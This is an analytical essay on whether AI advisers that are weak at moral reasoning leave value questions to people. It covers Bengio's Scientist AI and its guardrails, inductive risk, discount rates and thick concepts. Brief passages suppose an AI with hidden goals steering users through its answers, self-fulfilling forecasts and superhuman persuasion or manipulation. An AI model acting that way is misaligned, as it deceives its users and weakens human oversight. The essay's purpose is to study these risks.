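# Do Value Questions Stay with Humans When AI Advisers Are Weak at Philosophy?

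## The claim that people keep the value questions

An AI adviser is a system that people consult before they decide something, such as a chatbot that answers a medical question or a model that forecasts an epidemic for a health ministry. AI systems have become very good at science and engineering, but it is much harder to tell whether they are any good at questions about what is right or worth doing. Some people find it reassuring that AI may be weak at these value questions. They expect that people will decide them because the AI can handle only facts and techniques. This claim, called the safeguard here, is partly a philosophical one about what makes a decision somebody's own, and partly a prediction about how people behave when a machine gives them advice.

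A value question is about what is good, right or worth pursuing, and facts alone do not settle it. For example, a daughter may wonder whether to move her eighty-six-year-old father into a care home against his wishes. A doctor can tell her how likely he is to fall at home and what a fall would do to him. Even if she believes everything the doctor says, she still has to decide how much his wish to stay counts against his safety.

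Policy choices can have the same structure but involve more people. Suppose a ministry has enough vaccine for only one of two programmes. The first would save 1,000 people, most of them old, with an average of eight years left to live. The second would save 600 younger people with thirty years left each. The first would save more lives, but the second would save more years of life, 18,000 against 8,000. The minister cannot learn from further epidemiology whether to count lives or years of life.

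A philosophically weak adviser is an AI that reasons unreliably about questions with no agreed method of answering them, however good it is at science and engineering. The daughter's chatbot might get the fall statistics right, but put her father's wishes first on Monday and his safety first on Tuesday just because she reworded her question. The ministry's model might forecast deaths to within a few per cent, but when the minister asks what to count, offer an argument for counting years of life that would equally justify refusing treatment to everyone over eighty, a conclusion it rejects two paragraphs later. Such an adviser may answer every moral question in good prose, but its answers are a poor guide.

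### Who makes the claim

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner, gave one of the plainest statements of the division of labour in *AI Scientists*, a blog post of May 2023. He proposed an AI modelled on an idealised theoretical scientist, which would form theories to explain the available data but take no action in the world. He argued that people could then have much of the benefit of AI without first solving the alignment problem, which is how to give a machine that acts in the world goals that match human ones. In the first version of the post, he wrote that the machine would push research forward, "leaving the doing and the goals and the moral responsibilities to humans".

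He has since revised the post and removed that sentence. In the current text, people choose a threshold, and a safety check rejects any action whose probability of causing major harm is above it. The system itself could model what a particular person considers harm, along with the norms and laws of a particular society.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, worked the sketch up into a design, Scientist AI. It has two parts. A world model takes in observations and generates theories about what causes what, each with a probability that rises with how well the theory explains the data and falls with its length. An inference machine then takes a question X and a candidate answer Y, and returns the probability that Y is true. In principle it does so by averaging over the theories T, each weighted by its probability in the light of the data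 D:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

Suppose there are two theories of how a drug works, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Under the first the drug has a 90 per cent chance of helping a given patient, under the second 20 per cent. The machine returns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. It adds no recommendation to take the drug, and it carries no memory of the exchange into the next query. (Whether a bare probability is really free of values is a separate dispute, in the philosophy of science.)

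The design of Scientist AI rests on a theory of what makes an AI dangerous. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. They define goal-directedness as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. On their account, having a goal requires an "(arbitrary) choice of what to value", and Scientist AI makes no such choice.

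The 2025 paper is much vaguer than the old blog post about who decides value questions. Its executive summary, its definition of the system and its chapter on applications contain no sentence that assigns these questions to people. They come closest in the passages on guardrails, where Scientist AI checks another AI's proposed actions. It works out the plausible readings of a safety rule or "moral injunction", then estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a preset limit. The limit reflects what the paper calls "our risk tolerances".

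Suppose the rule is "do no serious harm to patients", the limit on risk is 1 per cent, and an AI agent proposes to share a hospital's records with a research firm. The plan carries a 0.1 per cent chance of bodily injury to a patient, a 0.5 per cent chance of severe distress and a 40 per cent chance of a serious loss of privacy. If "harm" can plausibly include loss of privacy, the guardrail blocks the plan. If not, the total risk is at most 0.6 per cent and the plan goes through. People wrote the rule and set the limit, but the machine decides whether loss of privacy counts as harm, and that determines the outcome. The design leans towards caution, since one plausible reading is enough to block an action and the guardrail can refer an ambiguous case to a person, but it still falls some way short of leaving moral responsibility to humans.

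Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a machine which only answers questions can change the world, because its users act on the answers. They worry that a system with hidden goals could use its answers to pursue them, or that a forecast could make itself true, as when a prediction about an election shifts the vote. To address these risks, they propose asking the machine what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, and having a second copy of the system check whether releasing the answer would do harm or violate ethical constraints. Neither remedy does much for a user who gets an honest but poor answer to a moral question and takes it too seriously.

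In a May 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio described a later version of the plan for training the predictor. Most of the training text would carry a tag marking it as something somebody said, which may be true or false. A much smaller set of statements, such as verified proofs and scientific measurements, would be tagged as fact. Bengio acknowledged that there is usually no ground truth about what people actually want, only what they have said, which is often contradictory. He expects the system to handle this by looking for the best explanation of why they said it. That may work, but the division also suggests how an AI might become strong in science and weak in philosophy, since nearly all the verified statements would be about science or mathematics.

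Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that he now wants to build an agent out of the predictor, by using it to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. Somebody has to write that safety goal, and deciding what to put in it is a value question.

Heads of state have made a similar promise. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same talks, Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).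 Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026) had covered an earlier round of talks in September. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported a White House statement that applied the same idea only to nuclear weapons.

These formulas differ more than they seem to, because someone can be involved in a decision without having the power to settle it. An officer with twenty seconds to approve a strike plan would be involved, but might have little control. In the AsiaOne report, Bessent even speaks of human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI), which implies that the AI makes the decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

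Bengio wants to keep goals out of the machine by design, and would be happy for it to be as competent as possible. The two presidents want to keep a right of approval. Neither position includes the claim that incompetence at philosophy would itself protect human judgement, so that claim needs its own argument.

### The case for it

There is a good argument for this claim when the AI has no moral views. Such an AI cannot press on the minister a preference for saving years of life over saving lives. It may get the death toll wrong, but errors of that sort tend to be discovered, and people then trust its next forecast less. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, compared such a system to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. A forecast of rain doesn't settle whether a picnic is worth getting wet for.

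If an AI does answer moral questions but answers them badly, people have a chance to notice. They might catch it giving opposite verdicts on two versions of the same dilemma, and then treat its next verdict with caution. With luck, they discover the problem on small matters before they ask it about large ones.

An AI that is good at moral argument might be worse than one that is bad at it. People would have a respectable reason to follow it, and after some years they might lose the habit of working out moral questions themselves. Bengio and colleagues compare superhuman persuasion to the power of an intelligent adult over a child.

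This case has force, especially the comparison with a gifted persuader, but its first two arguments are about different kinds of AI. An AI with no moral views has none to impose, but it also makes no moral blunders that might put people on their guard. An AI that does make such blunders has moral views, or at least produces sentences that read like them, and these can influence people who don't notice the blunders. Defenders of the safeguard have to say which kind they mean. Current chatbots are plainly the second kind, since they answer moral questions when asked.

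People may also fail to notice the adviser's incompetence. They can easily see that a bridge has fallen down, but the daughter needs some of the skill the adviser lacks to see a flaw in an argument about the care home. Bengio and colleagues trace an AI's possible advantage in persuasion to greater knowledge, better reasoning, skill at psychological manipulation and a willingness to ignore ethical limits. An AI could have most of these and still be very bad at the foundations of ethics.

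Even the machine without views is a weaker safeguard than it looks. A commenter on a forum summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. An AI that grades chess moves seems to have no goal, but if someone always plays the move it grades highest, it becomes a chess player without any change to the model. An adviser could become an agent in the same way. If a ministry always adopts the plan with the highest score, whatever determines the score also determines the ministry's policy, even if the machine has no goals.

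### Four premises

Stated as an argument, the safeguard has four premises:

1. Separability. Value questions can be separated from technical ones, so that an AI can answer the technical questions without answering the others along the way.
2. No wholesale adoption. People do not simply take over a weak adviser's moral answers.
3. Human control of the agenda. People set the options and their description. (The agenda is the set of questions and options put to the person who decides, and their order.)
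4. Adequate human judgement. People's own judgement is sound enough for the decision to count as theirs.

If all four conditions hold, people decide the value questions. In the vaccine case, each could fail while the other three hold. Separability fails if the model reports a single "benefit" column into which the programmers built a trade-off between lives and years, because the minister then receives an answer to the value question as a statistic. A second condition fails if the report contains no such trade-off, but she asks the model what she should count and copies its reply. A third fails if she thinks for herself about the two programmes, but the model has dropped another, which would split the doses, because it scored low on a criterion nobody mentioned to her. The last fails if the report is complete and neutral and she ignores the model's opinion, but she picks the second programme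 because 18,000 is a bigger number than 1,000.

An argument that depends on four premises is easy to overrate. If each premise held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). These figures are invented, and the result could be higher or lower if the premises aren't independent. People with poor judgement are probably more inclined to copy an adviser, so failures are likely to cluster. All four premises would then hold in more cases, but the remaining cases would be worse because more premises would fail at once.

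The fourth premise is compatible with people being entitled to decide badly. "Adequate" sets a lower bar than "correct", since otherwise no one could make a moral mistake on their own account. But someone whose choice would flip if the options were reordered or reworded has not obviously assessed the reasons at all, and it would be odd to call that choice her considered view merely because no machine had interfered. How often people fall below this bar is a question for psychology.

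### What "remain" can mean

Much of the disagreement about the safeguard comes from the word "remain". A promise that value questions will remain with humans can mean at least three things.

Formal authority is the right to make the final decision, regardless of what influenced it. A president has it over a missile launch, and a patient has it over her own surgery. A person makes a causal difference if the outcome would have been different had they chosen differently. Authorship, the most demanding of the three, means that the decision rests on the person's own assessment of the reasons.

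Three invented cases show how these differ. An official in a benefits office signs forty AI-drafted refusal letters a day without reading any of them. A singing teacher with a slow-growing thyroid tumour has nearly decided on surgery when a chatbot mentions something she had not considered, a small risk to the nerve that moves the vocal cords. She weighs it against the risk of waiting and decides to wait. A town asks its residents what to do with a disused railway yard. An AI reduces their 900 suggestions to flats, a supermarket or a car park, and a man who wanted allotments votes for the flats.

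| Case | Formal authority | Causal difference | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official who signs unread | Yes | Only by signing or refusing | No |
| The patient who hears a new reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The voter whose option is missing | Yes | Only among the listed options | In part |

Every answer in the first column is yes, which is a reason to give it little weight, because people can keep formal authority even if all four premises fail. A rule that a human must be "involved" in a military decision guarantees formal authority at most, and may not guarantee even that.

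The official makes a limited causal difference, because no refusal goes out without his signature, but his opinions about who deserves housing benefit don't affect the decisions. If the forty drafts had been approvals, he would have signed those too. If a family asked him why he turned them down, he could only read them the letter.

The patient made the decision herself, even though she would have had the operation if the chatbot had not told her about the nerve. She could have learned about it from a friend or a library book, and nobody would conclude that the book had made the decision. She understood why the nerve mattered, knew what her voice was worth to her, and could have chosen the operation anyway. Her judgement affected the outcome as well as the information. The case would be quite different if the chatbot had told her only that waiting was the right choice and she had gone along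 with that. This would be, or come close to, moral deference, which is adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it and not because one sees the reasons for it. Philosophers disagree about whether moral deference is always a fault.

The voter is the hard case. His preference for flats over a car park is his own, and he may have thought about it for a week. His single vote will rarely change the result, but that is true of every election, with or without AI. Yet he never got to answer the question he cared about, which was what the town should do with the land. He chose among three options but had no part in narrowing the list to those three. Every ballot leaves things out, and a clerk would have had to cut the list too. But the clerk would have been a person answerable to the council, and by the safeguard's own standard it matters that a person makes the cuts.

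The safeguard is worth having only if "remain" means that people work out the answers to value questions themselves. The idea was reassuring because human values would steer the outcome, and neither signing off on a decision nor making a forced choice ensures this. Defenders can keep the claim true by saying that people retain formal authority, but the claim then has almost no content.

### The reversed-advice test

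Experimenters can observe influence directly, but not authorship. In the reversed-advice test, they measure influence by giving randomly chosen groups opposite advice and seeing how far the groups' judgements differ.

Suppose 400 people read about a hospital with one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, a woman of thirty and a man of seventy who arrived an hour before her. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read a paragraph in which an AI recommends giving the bed to the younger patient. The other half read one in which the AI recommends giving it to whoever arrived first. The younger patient is chosen by 70 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second, so reversing the advice changes the result by 25 percentage points. With groups of this size, the margin of error is roughly nine points either way.

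In the first group 70 per cent agreed with the AI, and in the second 55 per cent did. This doesn't show that most people followed its advice, because many of them would have given the same answer without it. Random assignment solves this problem by making the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the direction of the advice. Adding a third group that gets no advice would show how much each recommendation changed people's choices. If 60 per cent of that group choose the younger patient, the first group's advice moved people by ten percentage points and the second group's by fifteen.

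The 25-point gap is an imprecise measure of the advice's influence. It equals the share of participants who follow the advice whichever way it goes, minus the share, if any, who do the opposite of whatever the machine recommends. The share of followers could therefore be anywhere from 25 per cent, if no one does the opposite, to 55 per cent, if 30 per cent do, which is the most these figures allow. The true share is probably near the bottom of that range, but the experiment alone cannot establish this.

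An effect of 25 points, or even 50, does not by itself show that people have lost authorship of their judgements. The singing teacher would contribute to such an effect, because her answer depended on what the chatbot told her, but the answer was still hers. If each recommendation came with reasons, part of the gap may come from people who met a consideration for the first time and gave it the weight they thought it deserved. One group read that the younger patient has more life ahead of her, and the other read that a hospital which makes exceptions to its queue will soon make them for the well connected. A sensible person could be moved by either reason. Similarly, jurors who heard only the prosecution would convict more often than jurors who heard only the defence, and that would be a reason to fault the one-sided trial before faulting the jurors.

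A better design separates the effect of the AI's reasons from the effect of its verdict. Everyone reads the same page of considerations on both sides, and only the last line, where the AI states its verdict, is reversed between groups. If the gap shrinks from 25 points to 4, most of the original effect came through reasons that people could assess for themselves. If it falls only to 22, people were mainly relying on the AI's verdict, and moral deference becomes the likely explanation. It isn't certain, because a verdict can also lead readers to reconsider the arguments that support it.

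Small effects are no more conclusive than large ones. The official who signs unread would score the maximum of 100 points, and in his case the test result matches the verdict about authorship. The voter would score zero. He might well vote for the flats whichever of the three options an AI recommended, but the allotments would be missing from both versions of the ballot.

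## Whether value questions can be separated from technical ones

The idea that experts can answer technical questions and leave the value questions to others is much older than AI. The German sociologist Max Weber (1904) gave it its classic form in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy*. He held that an empirical science can never provide binding norms for practical action, but that people can use it to work out whether a means will achieve their end, what else will follow, and therefore what else they value that they would have to give up. They can also use it to check whether their ends are consistent with one another. The person who has to act then weighs the values according to their own conscience and view of the world.

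Weber returned to the point in his lecture *Science as a Vocation*. He said a teacher can show students that their political position commits them to a means they dislike, so they must give up the position or accept the means. But he thought a teacher who makes that choice for them becomes a demagogue. He added that engineers and other technicians face similar trade-offs, but somebody has usually given them the goal.

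In the vaccine case, Weber's expert could tell the minister that the second programme saves 10,000 more years of life than the first, and that she cannot choose it if she also believes every life saved counts equally, whatever its length. But he could not tell her to give up that belief.

Weber did not think this made most policy a technical matter. In the 1904 essay he listed issues on which everyone seems to agree about the goal, such as poor relief and factory inspection, and called the agreement an illusion. He distinguished problems of social policy by the fact that technical considerations alone cannot resolve them. He also thought "to let the facts speak for themselves" was the most unfair way for a lecturer to push a political view.

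The philosopher Jürgen Habermas criticised this division of labour in "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion", which Sager (2007) dates to 1963 in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*. He distinguished three models. In the decisionistic model, which he traced to Weber, politicians who know little science choose the ends and direct a professional administration. In the technocratic model, the well-informed administration dominates the politicians. In the pragmatistic model, which Habermas preferred, the two sides work on ends and means together, and neither is in charge.

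Habermas had two main objections to the decisionistic model. One was that, under this model, reason cannot justify the choice of ends, so once the experts have finished, people can only pick between values without justification. The other was that values and techniques affect each other. New techniques give people new wants, and people tend to care less about values that no available technique can serve. If so, a society cannot settle its ends first and then ask experts how to achieve them.

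The first complaint is a stronger objection to Weber's view of values than to the division of labour. Weber described ultimate values as warring gods between whom each person simply has to choose. If that were right, it would be hard to see why it matters whether a person or a machine chooses. But the singing teacher who weighed her voice against the risk of waiting had reasons for her choice and could have explained them to a friend. People can reason about values and still want experts to keep to the facts. The second complaint is harder to answer because it applies even when everyone reasons well.

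### How much evidence is enough

The most influential argument against separability is narrower than Habermas's, and it concerns science itself. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began by setting aside some weaker arguments. Scientists make a value judgement when they decide to study cancer instead of beetles, and they bring human prejudices into the laboratory. His opponents could reply that the choice of topic comes before the science starts, and that prejudice is a fault that good scientists try to correct. Rudner wanted to show that value judgements are part of the scientific method even when scientists follow it perfectly. His argument goes like this:

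1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be, ethically, to make a mistake.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Anyone who accepts or rejects a hypothesis may be wrong, and has to weigh that risk by how bad each error would be. Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People rightly demand much more evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not start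 an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

The dependence on values is easy to calculate. Suppose an AI monitors reports of side effects from a new drug and has to decide whether to warn doctors that it damages the liver. Let p be the probability that it does. If the AI warns and the drug is harmless, patients go without a useful medicine, at a cost of C_false. If the AI stays silent and the drug is harmful, some patients lose their livers, at a cost of C_miss. Correct answers cost nothing. The expected cost of a warning is then (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of silence is p × C_miss. The AI should warn when silence costs more, which is when

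p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose p is 0.2. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the AI should warn. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the AI should stay silent. The evidence about the drug and the AI's skill in reading it are the same in both cases. A programmer who chooses 0.5 because it is in the middle has decided, perhaps without realizing it, that a ruined liver is no worse than a missed prescription.

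Values affect how sure a regulator needs to be that a drug harms the liver before she acts, but they aren't evidence that it does. However much she cares about preventing liver damage, her concern doesn't make the drug more likely to cause it.

### Reporting only the probability

Rudner's argument is weakest at its first step, the claim that scientists accept hypotheses. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis would involve a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. He thought they should report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

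Jeffrey imagined a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose the chance of live virus is 1 in 1,000. The physician might refuse any batch with a risk above 1 in 10,000, while the vet would tolerate 1 in 100. If a scientist only declares the batch "safe" or "unsafe", neither verdict suits both of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would deprive monkeys of a vaccine that was good enough for them. But if the scientist tells both that the risk is 1 in 1,000, each can make the right decision.

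Scientist AI follows much the same advice by reporting bare probabilities. The advice suits a machine better than it suited the scientists of 1956. Jeffrey conceded that his proposal did not resemble ordinary science, in which a textbook on electrodynamics states Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation to them. An AI, however, could attach a probability to every sentence it writes. In the liver example, it would report 0.2, and a hospital that feared missed injuries would act on that figure, while another might wait for more data. This strengthens the first premise, because nobody would have to program a threshold into the system.

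Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and so still has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that it is not scientists' job to accept hypotheses, including those about probabilities, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

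Jeffrey's argument seems logically stronger than Rudner's reply. Rudner assumes that having a degree of belief always involves a second belief about the degree. But a woman who takes an umbrella because she thinks rain is fairly likely has not also concluded that her confidence is exactly 0.7. In the same way, an AI can produce the figure 0.2 without first accepting a hypothesis about that figure.

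But there is a practical difficulty close to the one he raised, which is that somebody has to decide when to stop working on a probability estimate. An estimate of 0.2 may be a fair summary of the evidence so far whether it comes from 15 patients or 15,000, but the estimate from 15 is far more likely to change next month. Whether to collect another month of data before reporting depends on how much harm an early mistake would do. Jeffrey noticed a related problem in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory, which made the probability of a hypothesis on given evidence a matter of logic. Somebody still had to choose among many possible rules for calculating that probability, and Carnap called the choice a practical decision. Scientist AI's preference for shorter theories is a choice of this kind, although it is much harder to connect with anyone's ethical views than a warning threshold is.

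Jeffrey's proposal is also demanding for the people who receive the probabilities. Suppose a health ministry gets a briefing with fifty findings, each with a probability of 0.98. If the findings are independent, there is only about a 36 per cent chance that all of them are true (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). No minister can keep track of fifty separate doubts while making a decision, so she will ask which findings she can treat as settled. Whoever answers her, whether a human or the AI, is accepting hypotheses in exactly Rudner's sense. Steele revives Rudner's conclusion on similar grounds in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. Her argument concerns the form in which advisers have to communicate their results, and she holds that they must make value judgements for "deep-seated pragmatic reasons". For instance, an adviser whose report allows only "low", "moderate" and "high" must put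 a borderline risk in one category or another, and should consider which mistake would be worse.

### Choices made earlier in the inquiry

Jeffrey's proposal covers only the last step of an investigation. In *Inductive risk and values in science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) argued that the risk of error also arises earlier, when scientists choose a method, record their data and interpret them. If a mistake at any of these points could hurt people, scientists have to consider how bad it would be.

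Her main example, which she describes again in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, is a study of the industrial pollutant dioxin. Scientists gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin for two years and kept a fourth group as a control. They killed the rats, made slides of their livers and classified each slide as showing a malignant tumour, a benign one or none. The study was completed in 1978, and regulators relied on it. Over the next fourteen years, three other teams examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

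In an invented example, the high-dose and control groups each have fifty rats. In the high-dose group, 14 slides clearly show cancer and 8 are doubtful, while in the control group 2 are clear and 2 are doubtful. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides as cancer finds it in 44 per cent of the dosed rats and 8 per cent of the others, a difference of 36 points. One who leaves them out finds 28 per cent and 4 per cent, a difference of 24 points. The first pathologist's estimate of the added risk from dioxin is therefore one and a half times the second's. Too many false positives would lead to needlessly heavy regulation, while too many false negatives would leave people exposed to a carcinogen. Douglas reports that an industry-sponsored re-evaluation in the 1990s helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

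A defender of Jeffrey would say that the pathologists should have given each doubtful slide a probability of showing cancer, rather than forcing it into either category, and carried the uncertainty through to the final result. This looks like good advice for the slides, but Douglas doubts that scientists can follow it everywhere. Epidemiologists often learn the causes of people's deaths from death certificates, which are particularly unreliable for some rare diseases, such as soft-tissue sarcoma. Nobody knows the error rate well, and better records are expensive or don't exist, so the scientists have no precise uncertainty to carry forward. Toxicologists face a similar problem because they disagree about whether some carcinogens are harmless below a certain dose, and an estimate of the danger from a very small dose may depend almost entirely on which view they adopt.

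Douglas adds a version of Rudner's regress argument, which is that an estimate of uncertainty may itself be wrong, so somebody has to judge whether it is good enough. She writes that, as far as she knows, Rudner's critics have not addressed this argument, but Jeffrey did, in a single paragraph. Her practical examples are a stronger argument than the regress because they do not depend on whether reporting a probability counts as accepting anything.

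These choices matter a great deal for an AI that only reports probabilities. Suppose engineers train a system on the rat slides, using the labels of the pathologist who left out the doubtful ones. It might report a 0.28 probability of cancer for a new rat on the high dose, and the figure might be perfectly calibrated, so that 28 per cent of rats with that score have cancer by that pathologist's standard. A user could follow Jeffrey's rule exactly, with her own threshold and her own view of how bad each error would be, and still act on the pathologist's view of which errors matter.

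Douglas argues that scientists cannot avoid the problem by ignoring the consequences and choosing whatever seems most likely to be true, because nobody else is excused from considering the consequences of their errors. A driver who does not think about what might happen if he misjudges a bend is reckless, even if he is sincerely trying to judge it correctly. She accepts that values can play little or no part when the uncertainty is tiny or nobody could foresee the consequences of an error. A computer-checked proof carries almost no inductive risk, but ministers much more often ask for epidemic forecasts and estimates of side effects, which carry more.

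### An ethical choice inside a discount rate

Inductive risk is a problem of uncertainty, but a technical answer can contain an ethical choice even when every fact is certain. Suppose a government knows that a flood will do $1 million of damage in exactly 100 years, and asks an AI the most it should spend today to prevent it. Economists answer such questions with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year people must wait for it. The present value is the future amount divided by (1 + r)^100, where r is the rate. At 1.4 per cent, the damage is worth about $249,000 today, and at 4.3 per cent, about $15,000. A $100,000 sea wall would therefore be worth building at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

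The rate looks like a technical setting, but economists often build it from three parts:

r = δ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of people's consumption, which has to be forecast. η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer, and δ (delta) is the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. A rate of 1.4 per cent can come from setting δ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and growth at 1.3 per cent, and a rate of 4.3 per cent from setting δ at 1.5 per cent, η at 2 and growth at 1.4 per cent. The two growth forecasts are almost the same, and if both calculations used 1.4 per cent growth, the damage would still be worth about $226,000 on the first and $15,000 on the second.

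Nearly all of the gap comes from δ and η. Choosing δ means deciding how much the welfare of people born a century from now should count compared with that of people alive today, and choosing η means deciding how much more a dollar matters to the poor than to the rich. An AI that answers "$15,000" has therefore answered both of these value questions.

Some economists deny this. They infer the rate from what people earn on their investments, and say that they are reporting preferences, not judging them. They have a point about opportunity cost. If the government could put $15,000 into a fund at 4.3 per cent and leave it alone for a century, the fund would pay for the damage, and the people of that time would have no reason to prefer a $100,000 wall. But few governments have ever set up such a fund. Without one, market rates show only how people trade off their own earlier and later consumption,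 and it takes a moral argument to conclude that a state may treat other people's grandchildren the same way.

An adviser that notices this problem can deal with it fairly easily. It can print a table of present values at several rates, explain what δ and η mean, and let the government choose. The vaccine model can do the same by reporting lives and years in separate columns. This approach extends Jeffrey's advice from probabilities to values, and it works because the ethical choice involves only one or two numbers near the end of the calculation.

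### Words that describe and evaluate

Other value judgements are in the words of the question. If the daughter asks a chatbot whether it is safe for her father to go on living at home and it answers "no", it is telling her something about his chance of falling and also implying that the chance is higher than he ought to accept. Philosophers call words like "safe" and "healthy" thick concepts, because they both describe and evaluate. When a committee lowers the cut-off for high blood pressure, many people who counted as healthy become patients without any change in their blood pressure.

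In *Cartography of pathways*, a paper on how scientists should advise on environmental policy, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) find such terms throughout official assessments, including "efficiency", "vulnerability", "development" and "risk". Assessing risk requires deciding which outcomes count as harm, even though the word sounds neutral. The daughter's chatbot might include a broken hip in the risks of staying at home but omit the loss of his garden from the risks of leaving. *The Political Literacy of Experts* makes a similar point about regulators, who can't apply a phrase like "acceptable risk" without taking a side on questions about which reasonable people disagree.

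One remedy is to separate the facts in a concept from the value judgement. The chatbot could avoid the word "safe" and tell the daughter that her father has, say, a 30 per cent chance of a fall in the next year and a 3 per cent chance of breaking a hip. This works well for "safe", because the daughter still gets the information she needs, and she and her father decide how much risk is too much.

Replacing a value word with a measurement works less well for a word like "dignity". If someone asks a chatbot which of two care homes treats its residents with more dignity, no single measurement can settle the question. The chatbot could report how long staff take to answer a bell and how many residents share a bathroom. But somebody had to pick those measures, and only someone who understands why dignity matters can see that they are relevant while the colour of the curtains probably isn't. Edenhofer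 and Kowarsch draw on the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued that facts and values are entangled in "thick" concepts like this one and that nobody can fully separate them. Other philosophers think that every thick concept divides into a description and an attitude, even if the description is long. The chatbot has a problem on either view, because it has to answer today and nobody has yet written the long description.

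Putnam's argument goes further than the premise needs. He held that science also depends on cognitive values such as consistency and coherence, and that these are basically the same kind of value as ethical ones. He may be right, but a preference for consistent theories does not settle whether the father should stay in his own house, so the safeguard would still hold if an AI turned out to value consistency.

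### Ends that change as people learn about the means

Weber's scheme requires people to have ends before they consult the expert, or at least to be able to choose them after the expert reports. The American philosopher John Dewey thought people usually discover what they want while working out how to get it. In his account of inquiry, people notice a problem, form a rough idea of what would solve it, consider possible means, and then judge both the means and the original goal by what the means would lead to.

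Edenhofer and Kowarsch give an example from climate policy. A government wants to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, and its experts recommend a carbon tax and subsidies for renewable energy. These policies lead to a large increase in crops grown for fuel. The crops take up land, food becomes more expensive, and the change in land use releases greenhouse gases. Food security was not on the list of goals because nobody had thought it was at stake. The government now has to add it, weigh it against the other goals, and perhaps reconsider the 2°C target itself. An expert who took the target as fixed would have given correct advice for the original goals, but the government's goals have since changed.

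The philosopher Henry Richardson holds a similar view of practical reasoning. He points out that people's ends are often too vague to guide a choice, and that they make progress by specifying those ends, which means working out more exactly what they require in the case at hand. The daughter may begin by wanting to keep her father safe. She then learns that the care home prevents falls by keeping residents in their chairs for most of the day, and that a pendant alarm would bring help to his own house within ten minutes. She realises that what frightened her was the thought of him lying on the kitchen floor all night. Information about means has helped her make her end more precise.

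This is a more detailed version of Habermas's second complaint, and it means that people can't just state their values once and leave the rest to the AI. But means can influence her ends without taking the decision away from her. Like the singing teacher, she learned something relevant and made up her own mind about it. She would have lost that chance if the chatbot had accepted "keep him safe" as a fixed target, found the plan with the fewest falls and recommended the home. It is therefore safest for experts and the people they advise to divide the work through a conversation in which people can reconsider their ends as often as they like. Edenhofer and Kowarsch want assessments to map several policy pathways and their consequences, and to be drawn up with the people affected. Although they hold that there are no facts without values, they still leave the final weighing of goals to fair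 democratic procedures.

### How much of the premise survives

None of these arguments shows that value questions and technical ones are the same. Douglas says plainly that evidence and values are different, and that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. A legislature cannot learn from any discovery about dioxin how much a case of cancer matters compared with a closed paper mill. But the premise also requires that an AI can answer the technical questions "without answering the others along the way", and this is false as it stands for most of the questions that governments and patients ask.

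A weaker form of separation is defensible. An adviser can identify the value judgements its answer depends on, state them, and show how the answer would change if the user made them differently. Warning thresholds and discount rates suit this approach because they are few, numerical and set near the end of the work. The small choices made earlier are harder to return to the user. Twenty of them with two options each would give more than a million versions of the report (2²⁰). The adviser would have to pick out the two or three choices that affect the decision, and the user would have to trust it about the rest.

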